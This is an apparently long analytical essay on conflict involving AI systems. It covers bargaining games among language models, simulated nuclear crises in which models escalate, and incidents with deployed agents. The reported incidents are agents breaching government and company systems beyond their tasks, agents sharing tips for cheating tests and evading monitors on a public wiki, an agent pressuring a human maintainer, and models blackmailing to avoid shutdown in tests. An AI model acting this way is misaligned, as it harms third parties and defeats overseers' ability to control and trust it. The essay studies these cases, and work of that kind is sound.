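In these games, the newer models cooperated less when defecting was to their advantage, but most of them were better at using rules that rewarded cooperation. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that often cooperated without any added rule, which it did about half the time in three of the four games. But it often failed to use a mediator that would have helped it. Its average result under mediation was 24%, compared with more than 85% for both versions of Gemini.

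### Contracts between AI agents

Real agreements usually cover a series of actions that the parties can't fully foresee. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studies such agreements with a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of a model cross a small board of mostly red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Six models played on 80 boards, usually once per board.

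The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to pay. On average, the models broke 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen3-30B broke 94%.

In some games, the players could negotiate a contract before moving. When software made the agreed payments automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in ordinary language, with a separate model deciding during play which moves the agreement covered.

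On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Under both kinds of contract, each player agreed to cover an average of about 1.3 of the 2 moves the other needed. But players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered everything.

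On other boards, one player could complete a route alone while the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is encouraging for the weaker side only if the stronger side bargains poorly, since a more skilful player would have demanded something in return or refused to sign. Humans would face the same difficulty with AI systems that no longer needed them.

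In both studies, the players could not disable or ignore the software that enforced the contracts. The experiments therefore support the claim that binding agreements would help, but not the claim that humans and powerful AI systems could make their agreements binding.

### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

A surrogate goal is a change that one side can make to its own AI agent so that threats target something harmless. Unlike a contract, it doesn't need the other side's consent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market, and Bob's AI agent decides how to respond.

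Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and gain Alice $300, and that the adverts would cost Bob $400. If the agent gives in half the time, Bob loses $300 on average. Alice gains $100 on average, because she gains $300 half the time and wastes $100 on adverts the other half.

Now Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on adverts. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in to half of her threats, so she still gains $100 on average. But when the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing, so his average loss falls from $300 to $100.

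This is a safe Pareto improvement, because Bob is better off and Alice is no worse off. Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would hurt Alice, and it could end in disaster if she had already committed to carrying out her threats.

The scheme fails if Alice doesn't believe the agent will treat the two threats alike. If she expects it to give in to the threat to burn money only 30% of the time, that threat is worth $20 to her, so she will threaten to run adverts instead. If the agent cares too much about burning money, Alice can use the threat to burn it to get more out of Bob than before. And if the agent tries to stop people burning money when nobody is making a threat, it may waste Bob's resources.

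Even a perfect match only makes Alice indifferent between the two threats. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts. But if she failed to notice the surrogate goal, this change would lead her to carry out the harmful threat more often.

Surrogate goals also protect only against threats made to win concessions. If an AI system attacked a city to take its land or power supply, a surrogate goal would have no threat to redirect.

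### Can language models adopt surrogate goals?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond in the same way to an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They used 101 scenarios, each with one threat of each kind, and the models could give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in.

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired behaviour. In the third method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model replaced that threat with the corresponding ordinary one, then answered the new version in a fresh conversation with no sign that anything had changed. Hiding the change matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less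 inclined to give in to it. The fourth method added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

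These results show that a developer can give a language model roughly the right responses. They don't show whether a rival would believe that the model will respond that way, because the threats were fixed text and no one in Alice's role had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The choices were also very simple. A real business could answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also harm a third party, who might then join the dispute, whereas burning money would not involve that party.

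### What such games can show

The models' agreement with the theory doesn't show that all capable agents would reason the same way, and the models' training weakens it as evidence. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of game theory, and GPT-5 justified its attacks in textbook terms. A model that attacks because the game has a known end may be applying an argument it has read. Such attacks would still matter if people let these models make real decisions.

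In most of these studies, the researchers also told the models to pursue their own payoff, so selfish behaviour was partly obedience. The results can show how well a model pursues a given goal when interacting with others, but not what goals an AGI would have. The sharing game is more informative on this point, because o3 fell short of the cooperative goal in its instructions.

The models also had nothing real at stake. A model that lost a war in Chupilkin's game didn't lose computing power or face deletion, and it may have recognised the situation as an exercise. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that the appearance of a test can change a model's answers. Developers have also released newer models since these studies. The surrogate-goal experiments used models from about 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The exact percentages will soon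 be out of date, but a difference that holds across several models, such as the effect of knowing when a game will end, may last longer.

With those limits, the experiments support three predictions from the theory. Cooperation breaks down when players know which round is last, promises are unreliable when nobody enforces them, and enforceable agreements let selfish players cooperate. The experiments also give some support to the idea that war is more likely with more parties, but only from a comparison of two agents with three.

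Fearon's two main explanations for war remain untested. The players knew the rules and the payoffs, so none could bluff about hidden strength. Chupilkin lists private information and shifting power among the things his game left out. He also didn't vary the advantage of striking first, so we can't tell from his results how large it must be before peace fails. None of the studies had each player make a binding demand before learning what the others had demanded.

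Some of these tests would be easy to run. In the earlier two-round example, humans start with an 80% chance of winning a war and, in theory, should attack only if their later chance will be below 35%. Researchers could give a language model those numbers and raise the later chance step by step. If the language model kept attacking well above 35%, or made peace well below it, the bargaining model would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

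## Simulated nuclear crises led by language models

In a crisis simulation, a language model leads or advises a country in a dispute that could become a war. These simulations include allies, armies and reputations, so they are closer to real politics than the abstract games are, but they also make it harder to tell why a model acted as it did.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries while another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Peaceful actions outnumbered hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated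 crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

Two larger studies followed in 2026, and their main results seem to contradict each other. In one, nearly every game reached the level of nuclear use. In the other, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about crises.

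### A game that rewards escalation

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and State Beta has 347, but Beta has the larger army. Payne loosely based the states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

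Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its rival's next move. It then sends a public signal and chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both states move at the same time. They choose from 30 actions, ranked from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models see descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that the software uses to rank them.

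The state that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two actions is wider. A state wins outright if it leads by 5 points. Otherwise, the state with more territory when time runs out wins.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told of the accident.

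### What the 95% refers to

Each model led a state 14 times, counting a game against a copy of itself as two. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat of a strategic strike or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

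Tactical use here means smaller nuclear strikes on military targets, while a strategic strike would destroy cities.

Most press reports led with a figure of 95%, which Payne gives for two different results. He writes that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both can be true, since each works out at 20 of the 21 games. The table implies that models signalled in 41 of 42 cases, so both sides signalled in all but one game. Nuclear weapons were also clearly not used in one game, in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

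King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the first meaning in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave only the second. Common Dreams, a news site, went slightly further and wrote that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons" in 95% of scenarios, although some of the escalation was accidental. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% of games. The actual share of games was higher, but 75% is close to the share of cases in which a model leading a state reached tactical use (32 of 42, or 76%).

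Even the 20 games may include some in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the rungs above tactical use are threats to launch a strategic strike, so a state that only makes such a threat still counts as having passed tactical use. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, though nuclear strikes may have followed in those games.

A game also counts if a model reaches that level just once. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, which criticises the study and its press coverage, points out that actions at or above tactical use made up at most 11% of any model's actions.

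### Three all-out wars, one of them deliberate

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

The other two were both accidents involving GPT-5.2. In one, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, the rung just below all-out war, and in the other, a series of tactical strikes, three rungs below all-out war. The accident rule therefore accounts for all of GPT-5.2's 14% in the table. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* counted three strategic strikes in its headline without separating the accidents. Live Science wrongly reported that no model had chosen all-out war.

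The critical essay objects that accidents in the games could only make things worse. A real mishap might also weaken or stop an attack. The simulated accidents happened 46 times and affected 18 of the 21 games. The essay also criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach all-out war. That criticism is fair, but GPT-5.2 still took a serious risk, because in the first case it chose a rung from which any accident would lead to all-out war.

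The models also never told their rivals that an accidental escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Their rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Gemini planned to take advantage of one accident, reasoning that it now looked more reckless than it was. Their silence resembles Fearon's account of private information, in which parties hide facts that might have prevented a war. Honesty might not have helped much, though, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also have claimed that the attack was an accident.

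### GPT-5.2 and the last turn

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of cases and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

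In one game, the two states competed for a mining concession that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini judged that GPT-5.2's nuclear threats were a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

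The reasoning is much the same as in Chupilkin's game with a known end. A losing state can hold back and hope to recover as long as another turn remains. On the last turn, it has nothing to lose by escalating, and its rival cannot respond.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. The models were told that their state's survival was at stake in two of the four deadline scenarios and in none of the open-ended ones. But GPT-5.2 also reached the level of tactical use in all its games about the mining concession and a disputed territory, where the stakes were lower, which suggests that the deadline made a large difference. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

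Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, and that enough pressure can overcome that restraint. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 took steps to limit the damage, such as avoiding cities.

### Why nobody conceded anything

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Choosing at random would have produced concessions 27% of the time. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

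This is one of the study's most alarming results, but the rules explain much of it. A state that conceded while its rival stood firm lost territory and got nothing back. Several scenarios also included warnings that a state would lose its allies or encourage new challenges if it backed down. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post, answers the question in its title with "No, Just Following the Rules of a Zero-Sum Game", meaning a game in which one side can gain only what the other loses.

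In the bargaining model's terms, Payne's game has almost no bargaining range. The players have no way to agree on a division of the territory that both would prefer to continued fighting. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about whether they would accept a good compromise.

The course of a crisis depended on which models were playing as well as on the rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 and its copy stayed at low levels of escalation for 40 turns. When Claude played against Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis reached strategic threats, and the game ended after 16 turns.

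### Threats and signals

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made a rival back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from warnings to strikes. The rate was lower after actions at or above tactical nuclear use, though the paper gives it as 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated after 27% of them and either carried on at the same level or escalated after the other 73%. Payne concludes that threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, but this doesn't follow from the 73% figure, which combines escalation with carrying on at the same level.

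GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and usually acted on them. Even so, their rivals gave way at similar rates, 27% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude.

Claude's other signals were less reliable. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but never adjusted to it. It would be very hard to keep a war limited against an adversary that is honest only when little is at stake.

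### The benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight language models single questions instead of running a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The other 75 were split equally among arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries involved and adding sentences. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

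In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one example, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and the model must recommend an American response.

The last two columns of the table combine nuclear threats and nuclear use.

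| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers agree | Nuclear options when advising the United States | Nuclear options when advising North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% | 39% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 10% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 13% | 55% |
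| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 12% | 33% |

Together, the nuclear options made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers, and nearly all of those were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could help make them seem normal.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts with such mixed results. A single answer therefore reveals little about what a model tends to do. More consistent models were not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to choose nuclear use.

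How often the models chose nuclear options depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged over all eight models, these options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, two enemies who consulted the same model could get very different advice about the same situation.

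Framing mattered less. The researchers added one sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five. Replacing the strategic strike with a tactical one had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Since the sentence about survival never appeared alone, its own effect is unknown.

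A model that was cautious in a crisis wasn't always cooperative elsewhere. Claude declined to join arms-control agreements 54% of the time, more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 98% of cases, though each of those prompts included an official's opinion, such as a concern about violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

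### Why the two studies differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain why their results differ. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers in the benchmark, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of cases in Payne's simulation.

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts answers. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 47% of games would include at least one. But this can't explain the gap for GPT-5.2, which at its benchmark rate would use a nuclear weapon in fewer than one in 500 games of 20 turns.

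Payne's game and the benchmark also put models in very different situations. Payne's game is long, and each side responds to what the other has done, so a small step can lead to a larger one. The game must have a winner, and a player wins by escalating further than its rival. Each benchmark question starts from a fixed situation, and nothing follows from the answer. Models had no score to gain or lose in the benchmark, and they chose no escalation in 32% to 58% of their answers.

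The models' roles differed too. In the benchmark, they gave recommendations as advisers, while Payne cast each model as a head of state with a personality. His description of Beta's leader includes the words "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the descriptions didn't determine how the models behaved. The descriptions could still have made all the models more aggressive.

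The menu of options affects both results. In the benchmark, two of the five options are nuclear, so random answers would be nuclear 40% of the time. All eight models were well below that. The menu also leaves out many ordinary diplomatic options. When the researchers repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. In arms control, they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original question let them only accept or refuse, which probably made them look less cooperative than they were.

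### The reply from RUSI

Leo Keay, a guest contributor to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that simulations like Payne's are too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. Keay gives models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and makes them weigh escalation against restraint. He runs each scenario hundreds of times, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030.

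In these simulations, states tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war, rather than when the state itself was about to collapse. The strikes were usually limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

Keay's more realistic scenarios are an improvement, but he doesn't report how often any of this happened. Material about limited nuclear war could also lead a model to produce limited nuclear wars. His results are fairly close to Payne's, since both found that nuclear use usually stopped short of all-out war. Keay also uses models to explore what human governments might do, whereas Payne studies how the models themselves reason.

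The essay on accidents suggests a more hopeful possibility, that nuclear treaties might one day include AI systems that could veto a human decision to escalate but could never start an attack. Such a system would have to be far more consistent than the models in the benchmark, because otherwise leaders could keep asking until it allowed the escalation.

### From simulated states to AI systems

These studies are most relevant to wars between humans who take advice from AI. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence which options a leader sees, and Payne told Axios that militaries already use such models to support decisions.

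These simulations provide much less evidence about a war between humans and AI systems. The models played states whose goals came from a prompt, and nothing in the prompt concerned the model's own future. A model that would use nuclear weapons as Premier Beta might not fight the people who run it, and a model that gives a government peaceful advice might still resist being shut down.

Payne's scenarios about a rising and a declining power appear to test preventive war. In every one of these games, models argued for acting before their chance was gone. They may only have been repeating their prompt, since Claude attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions.

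The effect of deadlines seems more likely to carry over, because it appeared in both an abstract game and a detailed crisis. An AI system that knew when its developer planned to replace it would also face a deadline for acting. GPT-5.2 would have seemed safe to anyone who saw only its open-ended games, so developers checking whether a system would stay peaceful should also test it as a deadline approaches.

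## What incidents with deployed systems show

Incidents with deployed systems affect people who never agreed to take part in a test, and they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can rerun them with one condition changed. A war like the one in Goldstein's model would involve parties with opposed aims, a failure of bargaining or signalling between them, and responses by one side that led the other to escalate. No known incident with an AI system as a party has all three features, but several have one or two.

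### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that markets had been nervous all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. Staff from the commission and a second US regulator reconstructed the crash, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their final report.

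The trouble began with E-minis, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms sell E-minis they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
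| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-speed firms then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even with no new buyers. The company had once made a similar sale using human traders and programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

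Buyers and sellers always have opposed interests, but these traders had no dispute to settle. The program mistook heavy trading for a sign that there were plenty of buyers, and each firm's reaction then provoked stronger reactions from the others. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's reactions faster than people can correct them. It does little to explain why rational parties would fail to make a deal.

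A five-second pause was enough because the exchange could halt all E-mini trading at once. No similar pause covered all trading in individual shares, where the disorder lasted longer. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades afterwards, but a missile strike could not be reversed that way.

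### The Medicare breach

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents involving AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. It published its first six reports on 16 September, with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October the total had reached 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

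The best-documented case occurred before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, when an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents tabled in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then took public and non-public files from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the agent ran on an internal model that was still in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

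The agent's goals conflicted with the Australian government's only because its task led it to data that the government kept private. The agent had no known dispute with Australia and made no known demand. Nobody in the government noticed the intrusion for months, so the agent had no response to react to.

Communication broke down among the humans. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

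Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September at the United Nations. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*) and told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

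The dispute then eased. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences. Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Australia had no reason to mistake the Medicare breach for an American attack. A government might react very differently if an agent from a rival country's company broke into a military network during a crisis. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would help only if the company knew what its agent had done, and OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 days.

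### Agents and moderators

Another case came closer to a contest between humans and AI systems. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, as a message board to share tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests and avoiding human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports the findings of the Nightingale collective, an independent group that counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup.

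The agents and the moderators had opposed aims, and the moderators' response changed what the agents did, but the agents only moved their messages. There is no report that they punished the moderators or offered to leave on certain terms. According to SiliconANGLE, addresses on OpenAI's own network first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. These were low-power systems in Salib and Goldstein's terms. If OpenAI staff shut them down, as the Nightingale researchers believe, it took about a day.

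SiliconANGLE also reports that some wiki pages helped the agents work out when their sessions were about to end. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the simulated crises when it knew which turn was last. Nobody has reported similar behavior from the wiki agents, but they were gathering the information they would need for it.

In July, a different group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a file-sharing service during a cybersecurity test, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases fit Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion better than their category of conflict.

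OpenAI said in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after it started working with the company on it. It confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, and said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already described. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked OpenAI about other cases and it refused to answer. The European Commission received a report on the wiki incident but would not say when.

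OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, but let them review only about one week of events and spend only a few days at its offices. The public record of such incidents therefore depends heavily on what the company chooses to look for and disclose.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly a military can attack with help from AI. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

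The pace alone doesn't show that humans had stopped checking targets. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, which seven people at a time could work through in a day. A commander's judgement about how the enemy would interpret the whole campaign would be much harder to speed up.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the strike,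 as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

If outdated intelligence was the cause, a slower process might have led to the same mistake, though it would have left more time for someone to catch it. This war was between states, whose leaders decided to fight it. The figures for Maven cover only one side's targeting, so they are weak evidence on the risk of a flash war.

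### Failures that appear only when agents interact

A company can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know what will happen when that agent meets others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine this problem in a report that the Australian government commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation. They argue that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach, and they distinguish three settings by how much authority the agents have in common:

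- Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent and can intervene anywhere in the system.
- Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules, but none controls the whole system.
- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The futures market of 2010 was closest to federated governance, because the trading firms were rivals but all had to obey the exchange's pause. OpenAI's wiki agents all belonged to one organisation, which should have made them the easiest to govern. But on a public site, the first people to confront them were moderators, who could delete pages but not stop the agents. Two hostile armies would be in a worse position than either, because each would have a reason to prevent the other from stopping its own systems.

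Reid and colleagues list failures such as agents coordinating in secret, messages between agents that people can no longer follow, and problems that arise faster than human overseers can deal with them. A group of agents might also gain abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. The report leaves out cases in which a human owner breaks the agreed rules, so it doesn't cover attacks that one group of people plans against another. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. The report gives more support to worries about lost oversight than to any prediction of war.

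### Has an AI system threatened anyone on its own behalf?

The nearest case outside a test involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched his background and published a post attacking his character, according to The Decoder. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

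If Shambaugh's account is right, an AI system tried to pressure a human who stood in its way. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) is more cautious and says the agent "allegedly" published the post. The agent had a human operator, who later came forward. Even on Shambaugh's account, the agent was trying to get its code accepted, and there is no sign that it sought resources or protection for itself. It attacked him after he refused the code, without first offering him a choice.

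In another case, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and it removed a stranger from the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. To help its user, the assistant harmed someone who had no chance to negotiate, much as a company might start a conflict whose harms fall on others.

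There appears to be no documented case of an AI system bargaining with humans or threatening them on its own behalf outside a test. In tests, Anthropic found that models resorted to something like blackmail to avoid being shut down. A few similar cases might have gone unreported in deployed systems, given how long OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

This absence is only mildly reassuring about more powerful systems, because the theory would not predict a war while developers can still switch their agents off. But damaging someone's reputation takes little power, so an agent could threaten to do that long before it could threaten a government. The warning sign would be an agent that made a demand before doing any harm and offered to hold back if the person gave in.

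## Why single-agent takeover received more attention

Many people say that AI researchers neglect conflict, but few have counted how many researchers work on it. Kasirzadeh (2024) writes that discussion of existential risk usually concerns abrupt disasters caused by advanced AI, and often leaves out damage that builds up through many smaller disruptions. Goldstein says that AI safety researchers and political scientists have completely neglected questions such as what political institutions AI systems might have. Both were arguing for more work on their own subject, so their statements aren't enough to establish neglect. The available counts show that few researchers studied several AI systems at once, but give less support to the idea that worry about single-agent takeover crowded this work out.

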